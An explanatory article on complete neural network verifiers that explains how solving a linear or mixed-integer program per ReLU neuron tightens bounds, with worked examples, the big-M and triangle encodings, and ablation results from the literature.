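# Tightening ReLU bounds with one linear or mixed-integer program per neuron in complete neural network verifiers

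## Background: verification queries, ReLU bounds and search trees

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove statements about how a trained network behaves on every input in a given range, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. A verifier, the program that looks for such proofs, usually has to search through many cases. The search is shorter when the verifier has narrow bounds on the values each neuron can take. One way to get narrow bounds is to solve two optimization problems per neuron, one for its smallest value and one for its largest. This takes a lot of computing time on all but small networks, so it is worthwhile only if it saves more time in the search than it takes.

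### Networks and queries

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron adds a constant (the bias) to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs to get its pre-activation value z, then applies an activation function to z. The activation function here is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. A layer with weight matrix W and bias vector b therefore turns its input x into max(0, Wx + b), entry by entry. The last layer usually has no ReLU. In an image classifier, the inputs are pixel intensities, the outputs are one score per class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score.

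A ReLU has two linear pieces. It is active when its input z is positive and inactive when z is negative. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a single linear function, which is easy to analyse. Verification is hard because the states are not known in advance.

Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, define a verification query as a region of inputs together with a region of undesired outputs. The verifier checks whether any input in the first region produces an output in the second. If one does, the query is satisfiable (SAT) and that input is a counterexample. If none does, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and the network has the desired property.

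The standard example is local robustness. Given a correctly classified image of a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset, the verifier checks whether changing each pixel by at most a small amount ε can change the label. The input region is a box with one dimension per pixel, and the undesired outputs are those where some wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. Verifiers often express this condition as one number. For three classes with true class 0, *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) describes appending a layer that computes min(y₀ − y₁, y₀ − y₂). The classifier is robust exactly when this number is positive over the whole box. Verification then means finding the minimum of one output, or at least a positive lower bound on it. The same methods can bound any neuron earlier in the network.

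A complete verifier answers every query correctly if given enough time, whereas an incomplete verifier sometimes returns "unknown". *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) explains the difference by the set of outputs each verifier considers. A complete verifier considers exactly the outputs the network can produce from the input region, while an incomplete verifier considers a larger set that contains them. If the larger set does not overlap the undesired region, the property holds. If it does, the result is inconclusive because the network may be unable to produce any of the outputs in the overlap. Using a complete verifier, Tjeng and colleagues found counterexamples for 4.38% of the test images for one MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1 and proved robustness for all the rest. A complete verifier also leaves some queries unresolved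 under a time limit, but a longer limit lets it resolve more of them.

### Stable neurons, unstable neurons and case splits

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) uses a toy network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, and two hidden neurons with pre-activation values x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂. The output y is minus the sum of the two ReLU outputs, and the property to prove is y > −5. Each pre-activation value lies between −4 and 4, so each ReLU output lies between 0 and 4. These bounds only guarantee y ≥ −8, which is too weak to prove the property. The property does hold, because the two pre-activation values have opposite signs, so at most one ReLU is active at a time and y never goes below −4.

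A neuron is stable if its bounds prove that its pre-activation value is never negative or never positive over the input region. A verifier can then replace its ReLU with the identity or zero, respectively, without introducing any error. A neuron is unstable if its bounds allow both signs, as they do for both neurons of the toy network. Instability depends on the bounds as well as the network. A neuron that is always active over the input region still counts as unstable if the verifier's bounds are too loose to prove it.

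A verifier can handle an unstable neuron exactly with a case split. It creates one subproblem in which the neuron is active, with the extra constraint z ≥ 0, and another in which it is inactive, with z ≤ 0. Suppose the verifier splits on the first neuron of the toy network. In the active case x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, so the second neuron's pre-activation value cannot be positive, its ReLU outputs zero, and y = −(x₁ + x₂) ≥ −4. By symmetry, y ≥ −4 in the inactive case too. Both subproblems therefore satisfy y > −5, which completes the proof.

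On larger networks one split is rarely enough, and the subproblems form a search tree whose root is the original query. At each node the verifier computes bounds under the assumptions made so far. If the bounds rule out every undesired output, the verifier closes the node. If it finds a genuine counterexample, the search stops. Otherwise the verifier splits on a neuron that is still unstable.

U unstable neurons have 2^U combinations of states, and in the worst case the tree must cover all of them. Ten unstable neurons have 1,024 combinations and fifty have about 10¹⁵. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so researchers don't expect to find a method that avoids exponential growth on every query.

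Verification takes far fewer splits in practice than in the worst case. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, also called Reluplex, on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Proving one property on 41 of the networks took about 1.5 million splits in total, or about 37,000 per network, and around 110 hours. The verifier ran out of time on the other four. They often found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs settled all the others, because each split tightened the bounds on other neurons.

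### Two families of complete verifier

These tools use two kinds of optimization problem. A linear program (LP) minimizes or maximizes a linear expression over real variables subject to linear constraints, and can be solved in polynomial time. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) also requires some variables to be integers, here 0 or 1, and is NP-hard in general. Gurobi is a commercial solver for both.

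Reluplex belongs to the family of verifiers built on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a technique from software and hardware verification. An SMT solver combines a search over true-or-false choices with a specialized procedure that checks whether the choices are consistent. In Reluplex, that procedure handles linear arithmetic and extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for LPs. It keeps a trial value for every variable, temporarily allows a ReLU's output value to be wrong for its input value, and repairs these mismatches one by one. In the ACAS Xu experiments, Reluplex split on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) says that Marabou began as a from-scratch re-implementation of Reluplex. Its developers have since replaced the core procedure and added other ways to compute bounds, some of which call Gurobi. When an SMT-based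 verifier finds that a set of assumptions is contradictory, it can record the combination and skip any later branch that contains it. Elsaleh and colleagues reused these records from one Marabou query in the next, related query, and achieved speedups of up to 1.9 times.

The other family, branch-and-bound, comes from mathematical optimization. It treats the query as the minimization of a single output. For each subproblem, the verifier replaces the unstable ReLUs with a relaxation, a set of linear constraints that every true input-output pair satisfies, and computes a lower bound on the output. If the bound is positive, the verifier closes the subproblem. Otherwise it splits the subproblem on a ReLU or on the input region.

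The families overlap. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) showed in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that Reluplex and Planet, another early SMT-based tool, are both special cases of branch-and-bound. In practice, tools differ mostly in how they compute bounds and on what hardware. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN, which computes bounds on graphics processors (GPUs), won the field's annual competition in 2026. NeuralSAT, which combines SMT-style learning with the same sort of bounding, came fourth. Marabou was not among the 13 tools listed, though in 2023 it had come second overall and first among verifiers that run on ordinary processors. A technique that speeds up Marabou may therefore do less for the current leaders, which divide their computing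 time differently between bounds and splits.

### Interval arithmetic and DeepPoly/CROWN

The fastest bounds to compute come from interval arithmetic. It starts from the range of each input and works forward one layer at a time, computing the smallest and largest values that the ranges allow for each weighted sum. These bounds can be loose because the method treats all the ranges as independent. DeepPoly and CROWN, two names for essentially the same analysis, bound each neuron with linear expressions instead of numbers. For an unstable ReLU, they use one straight line above its graph and one below. They then substitute these lines backwards through the layers until the neuron's upper and lower bounds depend only on the network's inputs. A simple formula gives the extreme values of a linear expression over a box of inputs, so no solver is needed.

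*When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) illustrates the difference with an example in which two inputs, x₁ and x₂, range from −1 to 1. Two neurons in the first hidden layer have pre-activation values x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, both between −2 and 2, and ReLU outputs a and b. A neuron in the second layer has pre-activation value a + 3b.

| Method | Upper bound on a + 3b | Reason |
|---|---|---|
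| Interval arithmetic | 8 | Takes a = 2 and b = 2 together |
| DeepPoly/CROWN | 7 | Upper lines give a + 3b ≤ 2x₁ − x₂ + 4 |
| Exact maximum | 6 | Reached at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 |

Interval arithmetic gives 8 because it allows a and b to equal 2 at the same time, although a reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1 and b only when x₂ = −1. The linear expressions preserve the dependence on shared inputs and lose precision only at the ReLUs. The lower bound is 0 in every case because a and b are never negative, so this neuron is stable and no verifier needs to split on it.

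The gain is larger on the earlier toy network, where the upper line for each hidden neuron is z/2 + 2. The two values of z cancel when the lines are added, so the ReLU outputs sum to at most 4 and y ≥ −4. This bound proves the property at the root, before any split, whereas interval arithmetic gave only y ≥ −8.

Marabou runs the DeepPoly/CROWN analysis by default at every new search state. Solver-based tightening also starts from bounds like the ones this analysis produces, because encoding an unstable ReLU in an LP or MILP requires initial bounds on it.

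However, neither interval arithmetic nor basic DeepPoly/CROWN makes full use of a case split. After the assumption x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 in the toy network, interval arithmetic still gives the second neuron the range −4 to 4, since neither input's range has changed. An LP solver that receives the assumption as a constraint finds an upper bound of 0. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes the same shortcoming in linear bound propagation. It also describes the remedy used in α,β-CROWN, which adds the split constraints to the propagation through extra multipliers that the verifier optimizes.

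### How tighter bounds shorten the search

One way tighter bounds help is by making more neurons stable. Zhou and colleagues point out that each neuron removed from the unstable set halves the worst-case number of subproblems, so removing ten cuts it by a factor of 1,024. The actual reduction can be far smaller. Stabilizing a neuron that the verifier would never have split on removes no split directly, though it still makes the description of the network more exact.

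Tighter bounds also help with neurons that stay unstable. The tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU is a triangle with area |l|·u/2, where l and u are the neuron's lower and upper bounds. Tightening the bounds from −4 and 4 to −2 and 2 reduces the area from 8 to 2. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) measures relaxation error by the area between the linear bounds and the true ReLU. A smaller triangle admits fewer impossible combinations of values, so the lower bound on the network's output rises and the verifier can close a subproblem before splitting on every neuron. The effect accumulates with depth because loose bounds in one layer loosen the bounds in all later layers.

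Tjeng and colleagues measured how much this can matter on an MNIST classifier trained for robustness. Their verifier first computes bounds and then passes the whole query to a MILP solver, which runs its own search. With bounds computed for the small box around each image, the solver explored 1.91 nodes and took 0.08 seconds on average. In a second run, they computed the bounds over all valid images and imposed the limit ε only in the final problem. For the same queries, these looser bounds raised the averages to about 650 nodes and 56 seconds. The comparison is extreme because the looser bounds ignored ε, and it does not show how much is gained by computing bounds with a solver instead of DeepPoly or CROWN.

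More recent results in Marabou show smaller gains. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) tightened bounds with constraints that link several neurons at once. On fully connected MNIST networks, the modified Marabou solved 49% more queries than the base version and cut the running time by 17%.

Computing such bounds takes time that the verifier could have spent on the search. Zhou and colleagues report that existing branch-and-bound tools tended to compute the hidden neurons' bounds once, at the root, and leave them fixed while refining only the bound on the output, because hidden neurons typically outnumber the outputs by several orders of magnitude. Two solver calls for every hidden neuron take far longer than one pass of bound propagation, even if the verifier makes them only at the root.

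## The program for one neuron: linear and mixed-integer versions

The two solver calls for a neuron use the same constraints, but one minimizes the neuron's value and the other maximizes it. The constraints describe the part of the network that can influence this value. All are linear except those for the earlier ReLUs. A verifier can encode these ReLUs exactly, which makes the program a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), or approximate them with linear constraints, which makes it a linear program (LP). The LP is usually much faster to solve, but its bounds can be looser.

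### The program in full

In mathematical optimization, solving two such problems per variable is called optimization-based bound tightening (OBBT). Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, write out the program for one neuron of a fully connected network. Suppose the neuron is in layer k and has weights w and bias β. Let h⁽⁰⁾ be the network's input, z⁽ⁱ⁾ the pre-activation values in layer i, and h⁽ⁱ⁾ the ReLU outputs of that layer.

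| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Objective | Minimize, then maximize, w·h⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + β |
| Input box | Each input lies between its lower and upper limit |
| Affine equations | z⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾h⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾ for each layer i from 1 to k − 1 |
| ReLU blocks | Constraints linking z to h for each neuron in layers 1 to k − 1 |

The program omits the other neurons in the target's layer and all neurons in later layers, because they cannot influence the target. If the target is in the first hidden layer, the program has no ReLU blocks either. The target's inputs then vary independently, so interval arithmetic gives the exact bounds, as Tjeng and colleagues point out, and the verifier needs no solver. For targets in later layers, the initial bounds on each earlier neuron appear as coefficients in that neuron's ReLU block.

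### The big-M encoding of a ReLU

Take one unstable ReLU with input z, output h, and bounds l < 0 and u > 0 on z. The big-M encoding adds a binary variable δ, which is 1 when the ReLU is active and 0 when it is inactive, and four constraints:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·δ
- h ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

If δ = 0, the first and third constraints force h = 0, and the second requires z ≤ 0. The fourth becomes h ≤ z − l, which has no effect because z is never below l. If δ = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h = z, and the first requires z ≥ 0. The third becomes h ≤ u, which also has no effect. Each value of δ reproduces one linear piece of the ReLU, and at z = 0 either value works. The name comes from the large constants, traditionally written M, that switch a constraint off. Here those constants are u and −l.

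The encoding is exact for any valid bounds, however loose. But if u were smaller than a value that z can take, the program would exclude some of the network's behaviour, and the bounds it produced for later neurons could be invalid.

A stable neuron needs no binary variable, because its block is just h = z if l ≥ 0, or h = 0 if u ≤ 0. This can remove most of the difficulty. For one MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues counted an average of about 116 unstable neurons per query at ε = 0.2. For a much larger network that classifies small colour photographs, the count was about 1,900 out of 107,496. Both networks were trained to be robust, so networks trained only for accuracy may have a larger share of unstable neurons.

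### From the big-M encoding to the triangle

To turn the MILP into an LP, the verifier lets δ take any value between 0 and 1. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) proves directly that this gives the triangle relaxation.

The constraints h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z do not contain δ, so they stay as they are. The other two both limit h from above. As δ grows, the limit u·δ rises and the limit z − l·(1 − δ) falls, because l is negative. Since h must respect both, it has the most room where they are equal:

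u·δ = z − l·(1 − δ), which gives δ = (z − l)/(u − l).

This value lies between 0 and 1 whenever z lies between l and u. Putting it back into u·δ gives

h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of h against z, this is the region below the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, it forms a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Every point of the triangle is feasible, because the δ just calculated satisfies both upper limits. The LP can therefore drop δ and use three constraints per unstable ReLU.

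The triangle has base |l| and height u, so its area is |l|·u/2. Because the area depends on the product of the bounds, the width of the range matters less than how close one end is to zero. Bounds of −5 and 5 give an area of 12.5, while bounds of −0.1 and 9.9, which are just as far apart, give about 0.5. When either bound reaches zero, the triangle collapses onto the ReLU's graph and the neuron is stable. The largest error in h occurs at z = 0, where the triangle's upper edge is |l|·u/(u − l) above the true output.

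The bounds l and u on earlier neurons affect the LP's answer, but if the solver finishes the MILP, any valid bounds give the same answer and tighter ones only save time.

### A worked example

This example, adapted from Liao and colleagues, has the same inputs and hidden neurons as the earlier comparison of interval arithmetic with DeepPoly/CROWN, but a different target. The inputs x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], so the pre-activation values a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂ lie in [−2, 2]. The target is b = 2h₁ + h₂ + bias, where h₁ and h₂ are the ReLU outputs and the bias is zero for now.

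**Interval arithmetic.** Each output is at most 2, so b ≤ 2·2 + 2 = 6. As before, no input makes both outputs equal 2, so b never reaches 6.

**LP.** With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper side of each triangle is h ≤ a/2 + 1. Therefore

b ≤ 2(a₁/2 + 1) + (a₂/2 + 1) = a₁ + a₂/2 + 3 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 3 ≤ 5.

The LP reaches 5 at x₁ = x₂ = 1. There a₁ = 2 and h₁ = 2, which is correct. However, the LP sets h₂ = 1 where a₂ = 0 and the real ReLU outputs 0, which is the largest error the triangle allows.

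**MILP.** The two binary variables allow four combinations of states:

| Active ReLUs | b as a function of the inputs | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3x₁ + x₂ | 4 |
| Only the first | 2x₁ + 2x₂ | 4 |
| Only the second | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The exact upper bound is 4, again at x₁ = x₂ = 1. A MILP solver can establish this without trying all four combinations of δ₁ and δ₂. It can start from the LP solution, where δ₁ = 1 and δ₂ = 1/2, and split on δ₂ because it is fractional. With δ₂ = 0, h₂ is 0 and b ≤ a₁ + 2 ≤ 4. With δ₂ = 1, h₂ equals a₂ and b ≤ a₁ + 2 + a₂ = 2x₁ + 2 ≤ 4. This one split proves the bound, so the first ReLU does not need a binary variable. Encoding only the first ReLU exactly would leave the bound at 5, so the tightness of a partial encoding depends on which ReLUs are encoded exactly.

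The lower bound is again 0 by all three methods.

A bias shifts all of these bounds by the same amount, and it determines whether the differences between methods matter:

| Method | Upper bound, no bias | Bias −4.5 | Bias −5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| LP | 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| MILP | 4 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

With a bias of −5.5, the LP already proves the neuron inactive, so a MILP isn't needed to establish stability. With a bias of −4.5, only the MILP proves it inactive. With a bias of −3, the neuron's pre-activation takes both signs, so no method can prove it stable.

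The same network shows how much the LP depends on earlier bounds. If the verifier had only the valid but loose bounds −4 and 4 for a₁ and a₂, the upper sides would become h ≤ a/2 + 2 and the LP's bound on b would rise from 5 to 8. The MILP would still give 4.

### Why the LP is never looser than DeepPoly

DeepPoly also gives 5 in this example. Both outputs have positive weights, so an upper bound on b uses only the upper lines, which are also the upper sides of the triangles. Substituting them backwards produces the same expression, 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 3.

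The methods differ on the lower side, where the triangle has two constraints, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. Liao and colleagues explain that DeepPoly picks one of them for each neuron, whereas the LP keeps both. Some versions of CROWN use a line with a slope between 0 and 1, which also follows from the two constraints together. Every point that satisfies the LP's constraints therefore satisfies DeepPoly's lines, so the LP's optimum is at least as tight as any bound those lines imply.

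This argument requires both methods to start from the same bounds on earlier neurons. The LP above, which used loose bounds and gave 8, is worse than DeepPoly using the correct range of −2 to 2.

DeepPoly's choice of lower line already matters for the lower bound on b. With h ≥ 0 for both neurons it gets 0, but with h ≥ z it gets 2a₁ + a₂ = 3x₁ + x₂ ≥ −4. Here one of the choices matches the LP. In other networks neither does. Take a single input x in [−1, 1], two hidden neurons that both have pre-activation value x, and the target c = h₁ − h₂. The true value of c is always 0. The upper line for h₂ is (x + 1)/2, which leaves three possible lower bounds on c:

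- DeepPoly with h₁ ≥ 0 gives c ≥ −(x + 1)/2, which is −1 at x = 1.
- DeepPoly with h₁ ≥ x gives c ≥ (x − 1)/2, which is −1 at x = −1.
- The LP uses both lower sides at once and gives −1/2, at x = 0.

If the target also had a bias of 0.75, the LP would prove it active and DeepPoly would not. The LP is strictly tighter when different lower sides matter in different parts of the input region, so that no single lower line per neuron is tightest everywhere. The LP can improve the upper bound of a neuron in the second hidden layer only if at least one of that neuron's weights is negative, because lower lines enter the calculation only through negative weights.

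### What each version costs

LPs can be solved in polynomial time, though solvers often use the simplex algorithm, which is usually faster despite its exponential worst case. Solving the exact program, a MILP, is NP-hard even for one neuron. Liao and colleagues give an upper bound of 2ᴷ LPs, where K is the number of binary variables, and note that Gurobi usually needs far fewer. In a full encoding, K is the number of unstable neurons in all earlier layers, so a MILP for a neuron in the second layer may be quick to solve while one near the output would take too long.

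Badilla and colleagues computed LP and MILP bounds for 96 MNIST networks, with a limit of one hour per bound, and found them "remarkably similar" overall. The largest gap was in a network with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons, where the LP bound was twice the MILP bound. The relative difference grew exponentially from layer to layer. They had trained all the networks with penalties on large weights and then removed the smallest weights, so the bounds may agree less closely on networks made without these steps.

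Extra constraints can tighten an LP without any binary variables. Tjeng and colleagues note that the triangle is no longer the tightest relaxation once z is a weighted sum of other variables with known bounds. In the worked example, h₁ ≤ 1 + x₁ and h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ hold whether or not the ReLU is active, and their average is the triangle's upper side. Likewise, h₂ ≤ 1 + x₁ and h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. With these constraints the LP gives b ≤ 2(1 + x₂) + (1 − x₂) = 3 + x₂ ≤ 4, the exact answer.

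Anderson and colleagues developed a general formulation in 2020 that achieves the tightest possible relaxation for each neuron, but it requires additional continuous variables. Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) report in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* that the formulation's inventors found no significant speed-up over the big-M encoding in their own experiments. Plate, Hahn and colleagues describe big-M as still the most widely used encoding.

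### Where the two encodings came from

Both versions of the program date from 2017. In *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Ehlers (2017) introduced the triangle to SMT-style verification with Planet, a tool built from the satisfiability solver Minisat and the open-source LP solver GLPK. Before its search, Planet minimizes and maximizes the value of every node in an LP that covers the whole network, then rebuilds the triangles from the new bounds and repeats until the bounds barely change. The LP also includes the condition a counterexample must meet, which tightens the bounds but makes them valid only for inputs that could still be counterexamples.

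Reluplex, from the same year, used a cruder relaxation, which Bunel and colleagues compare with the triangle. It has the same two lower sides but replaces the sloping upper side with the flat limit h ≤ u. For bounds of −2 and 2, its area is 6, while the triangle's is 2. In the worked example it gives an upper bound of 6, no better than interval arithmetic, because it allows h₁ = h₂ = 2 even when both inputs are 0.

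Ehlers tested Planet on 500 queries about a small network that predicts vehicle collisions. Gurobi and the SMT solver Yices were both too slow for practical use on their own. Once Ehlers added Planet's linear constraints to their input, Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet on most queries. This suggests that much of the benefit came from the tightened relaxation rather than Planet's specialized search, though Planet's slower LP solver also put it at a disadvantage.

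The early MILP encodings differ mainly in their constants. *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (Lomuscio and Maganti, 2017) uses one binary variable per ReLU and a single "sufficiently large" M for the whole network. It passes the entire query to Gurobi as a feasibility problem and does not bound individual neurons.

*Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) gave each neuron its own M, large enough to cover both its lower and upper bounds. The encoding has six constraints, two of which follow from the other four. Using the same M for both bounds loosens the linear relaxation when the bounds differ in magnitude. For l = −1 and u = 3, M must be at least 3, and with M = 3 the relaxation's upper limit on the neuron's output at z = 0 is 1.5, compared with 0.75 when l and u are used separately.

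Cheng and colleagues also tested how much the size of M matters, using MNIST networks with 100 or 200 hidden neurons. They compared a uniform M of 10,000 with constants from interval arithmetic. Five queries took more than 100 seconds but less than the one-hour limit under both settings, and the interval constants made only one of them faster. They then computed smaller constants by solving a small MILP for each neuron, and set the solver to branch on early layers first. With both changes, all five queries finished in 35 to 69 seconds, but some queries that had taken under a second took minutes. The experiment does not separate the effects of the two changes.

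Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, used separate constants for the two sides. They wrote the pre-activation value as z = h − s, where h is the positive part and s is the negative part, and used a binary variable to force one of them to zero. Substituting s = h − z gives the four constraints above. For each neuron, they maximized h to get the upper bound, then s to get the lower bound. Since neither part can be negative, this method can prove that a neuron is always active but not how far above zero it stays.

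Fischetti and Jo used these bounds to search for adversarial examples, slightly altered images that a network misclassifies. On a network with 54 hidden neurons, the commercial solver CPLEX finished 24 of 100 such problems within 300 seconds using its own bounds, and 98 using the tightened ones. The average time fell from 263 to 44 seconds. These figures exclude the time needed to compute the tightened bounds, but Fischetti and Jo computed them only once per network, over all possible images, and reused them for every problem.

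Tjeng and colleagues wrote the encoding in the four-constraint form with l and u, and tried faster bounding methods before slower ones. They also observed that relaxing the binary variable gives Ehlers's triangle, which connected the MILP encodings to the relaxation Planet already used.

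## Which neurons to tighten, and in what order

Solving both programs for every neuron can take thousands of solver calls per query. The order matters because the bounds from one layer become coefficients in the programs for the next. Many calls are unnecessary because some neurons are already stable, and for others a quick test can show that no program will make them stable.

### The layer-by-layer procedure

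Verifiers usually tighten bounds from the input towards the output, which Plate and colleagues call the natural order. Badilla and colleagues give an algorithm of this kind. In outline, the verifier works as follows:

1. Compute initial bounds on every neuron by bound propagation.
2. Keep the interval bounds for the first hidden layer, where they are already exact.
3. Add the affine equations and ReLU blocks of the finished layer to the solver's model, with that layer's final bounds as coefficients.
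4. Minimize and maximize the pre-activation value of each neuron in the next layer, and keep every result that is tighter than the stored bound.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to the output layer.

The order matters because the LP for a later neuron uses the bounds already stored for earlier ones. In the worked example, if the second-layer neuron b = 2h₁ + h₂ is given a bias of −3 and feeds a third-layer neuron, its lower bound is −3 by every method, and its upper bound is 3 by interval arithmetic, 2 by LP and 1 by MILP. An LP for the third-layer neuron replaces b's ReLU with a triangle drawn from the stored bounds. At b = 0, where the true output is 0, the triangle allows an output of up to 1.5 if the stored upper bound is 3, 1.2 if it is 2, and 0.75 if it is 1.

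The triangle's slope depends on the stored bound for b, so the verifier has to solve b's program first and write the result into the coefficients of the third-layer LP. That LP also contains the constraints on the earlier layers, which prevent b from exceeding 2, but this implied limit doesn't change the slope. If the verifier worked backwards from the output, it would solve the deepest programs with the loosest coefficients and would have to solve them again.

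The benefit of LP tightening grows with depth. On a network with ten hidden layers, Plate and colleagues found that it made the last layer's coefficients about 100 times smaller than interval arithmetic did. Across their 1,080 networks, trained to approximate functions of two variables, it roughly halved the distance between the bounds.

One pass is enough if each program contains only the layers before the neuron it bounds. Planet needs repeated passes because its LP covers the whole network, so a tighter bound near the output can also tighten one near the input.

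### Why the first layer needs no solver

Interval arithmetic is exact for the first layer because the inputs vary independently. Setting every input with a positive weight to its upper limit and every other input to its lower limit attains the upper bound, so no solver can improve on it. This reasoning fails in the second layer because the neuron's inputs are ReLU outputs that depend on the same pixels.

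This exemption can cover most of the neurons in a convolutional network. In an MNIST classifier that Tjeng and colleagues tested, 3,136 of the 4,804 ReLUs are in the first layer, which has 16 filters at 14 × 14 positions each.

The exemption applies only while the input region is a box. A case split on a first-layer neuron adds a constraint that cuts off part of the box. In the toy network, for example, an LP could tighten the second neuron's bound after the split, but interval arithmetic could not. A verifier that tightens bounds inside the search tree may therefore gain from first-layer programs that would have been useless at the root.

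### Parallel solving and warm starts within a layer

The programs for one layer contain only earlier layers, so they don't depend on each other's results. Badilla and colleagues solved them in parallel, and Wu and colleagues say that Marabou's LP and MILP tightening can also run in parallel. However, the verifier must wait for the slowest program in a layer before starting the next layer, so wide, shallow networks benefit most from parallel solving. For example, an 800-neuron layer in one of Badilla and colleagues' architectures allows up to 1,600 programs at a time, while a 100-neuron layer in another allows only 200.

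For the same reason, the order within a layer does not affect the bounds. Plate and colleagues used a fixed order, noting that more elaborate ones had shown no advantage in an earlier comparison.

When a layer's LPs are solved one after another, the solver can start each LP from the previous one's optimal solution, which is called a warm start. The simplex method first finds a corner of the feasible region, then moves from corner to corner to improve the objective. Because the LPs in a layer share the same constraints and differ only in their objectives, the optimal corner of one is feasible for the next, and the solver can skip the search for a first corner.

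In the worked example, the LP for the maximum of 2h₁ + h₂ ended at x₁ = x₂ = 1 with h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1. If the next neuron in that layer computes h₁ + h₂, this point also gives the LP's maximum of 3, so the solver only has to confirm that it is optimal. Usually the solver still has to take some steps, but fewer than if it started from scratch.

A verifier can combine parallel solving with warm starts by giving each processor core its own copy of the model and a share of the layer's neurons. Warm starts help MILPs less than LPs because the solver has to build a new search tree to prove each bound, although an earlier solution is still feasible and gives the solver an initial value for the new objective.

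### Progressive tightening

Once a neuron is stable, tightening its bounds further no longer improves the encoding of its ReLU. Tjeng and colleagues built their method, progressive bounds tightening, around this threshold. It takes a list of bounding methods in order of cost and applies them to one neuron at a time:

1. Compute an upper bound with the cheapest method. If the best upper bound so far is zero or less, stop, because the neuron is inactive.
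2. Compute a lower bound with the same method. If the best lower bound so far is zero or more, stop, because the neuron is active.
3. Otherwise repeat with the next method. If none is left, return the best bounds and treat the neuron as unstable.

With interval arithmetic, LP and MILP as the three methods, the number of solver calls for b = 2h₁ + h₂ depends on its bias:

| Bias | Solver calls | Result |
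|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Active by interval arithmetic |
| −6.5 | None | Inactive by interval arithmetic |
| −5.5 | 1 LP | Inactive by LP |
| −4.5 | 2 LPs, 1 MILP | Inactive by MILP |
| −3 | 2 LPs, 2 MILPs | Unstable |

If the verifier runs a neuron's maximization and minimization in parallel, it cannot use the result of one to avoid the other.

Stopping early can have drawbacks in later layers. If interval arithmetic proves a neuron active, the verifier leaves its upper bound untightened. The block h = z does not contain that bound, but interval arithmetic in the next layer uses it, so the verifier may need LPs there that a tighter bound would have made unnecessary. A MILP bound can also be tighter than any bound the LP's constraints imply, so adding it to later LPs as a constraint may help even if the neuron is active.

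Tjeng and colleagues apply a similar rule when the network takes the maximum of several values, as a classifier does to choose a label. If one value's upper bound is below another's lower bound, the first can never be the maximum, so the verifier stops tightening it. On the 4,804-ReLU classifier at ε = 0.1, this rule eliminated an average of 6.57 labels per image.

The sign test can also end a solver call early. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) stops solving a MILP as soon as the proven bound determines the neuron's sign.

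### What each saving was worth

Tjeng and colleagues measured the effects of progressive tightening and two other features by removing them one at a time. The task was to decide robustness for the same MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1. They computed bounds with interval arithmetic and LP, but not MILP. Build time is the time spent on bounds, and solve time is the time the solver spent on the final MILP.

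| Measure | Every feature on | Without progressive tightening | Without restricted input domain | Without asymmetric bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean build time (s) | 3.44 | 7.66 | 1.49 | 4,465.11 |
| Mean solve time (s) | 0.08 | 0.11 | 56.47 | 133.03 |
| Mean total time (s) | 3.52 | 7.77 | 57.96 | 4,598.15 |
| Mean nodes | 1.91 | 1.91 | 649.63 | 1,279.06 |
| Median nodes | 0 | 0 | 65 | 105 |
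| Queries timed out | 0% | 0% | 0.47% | 3% |

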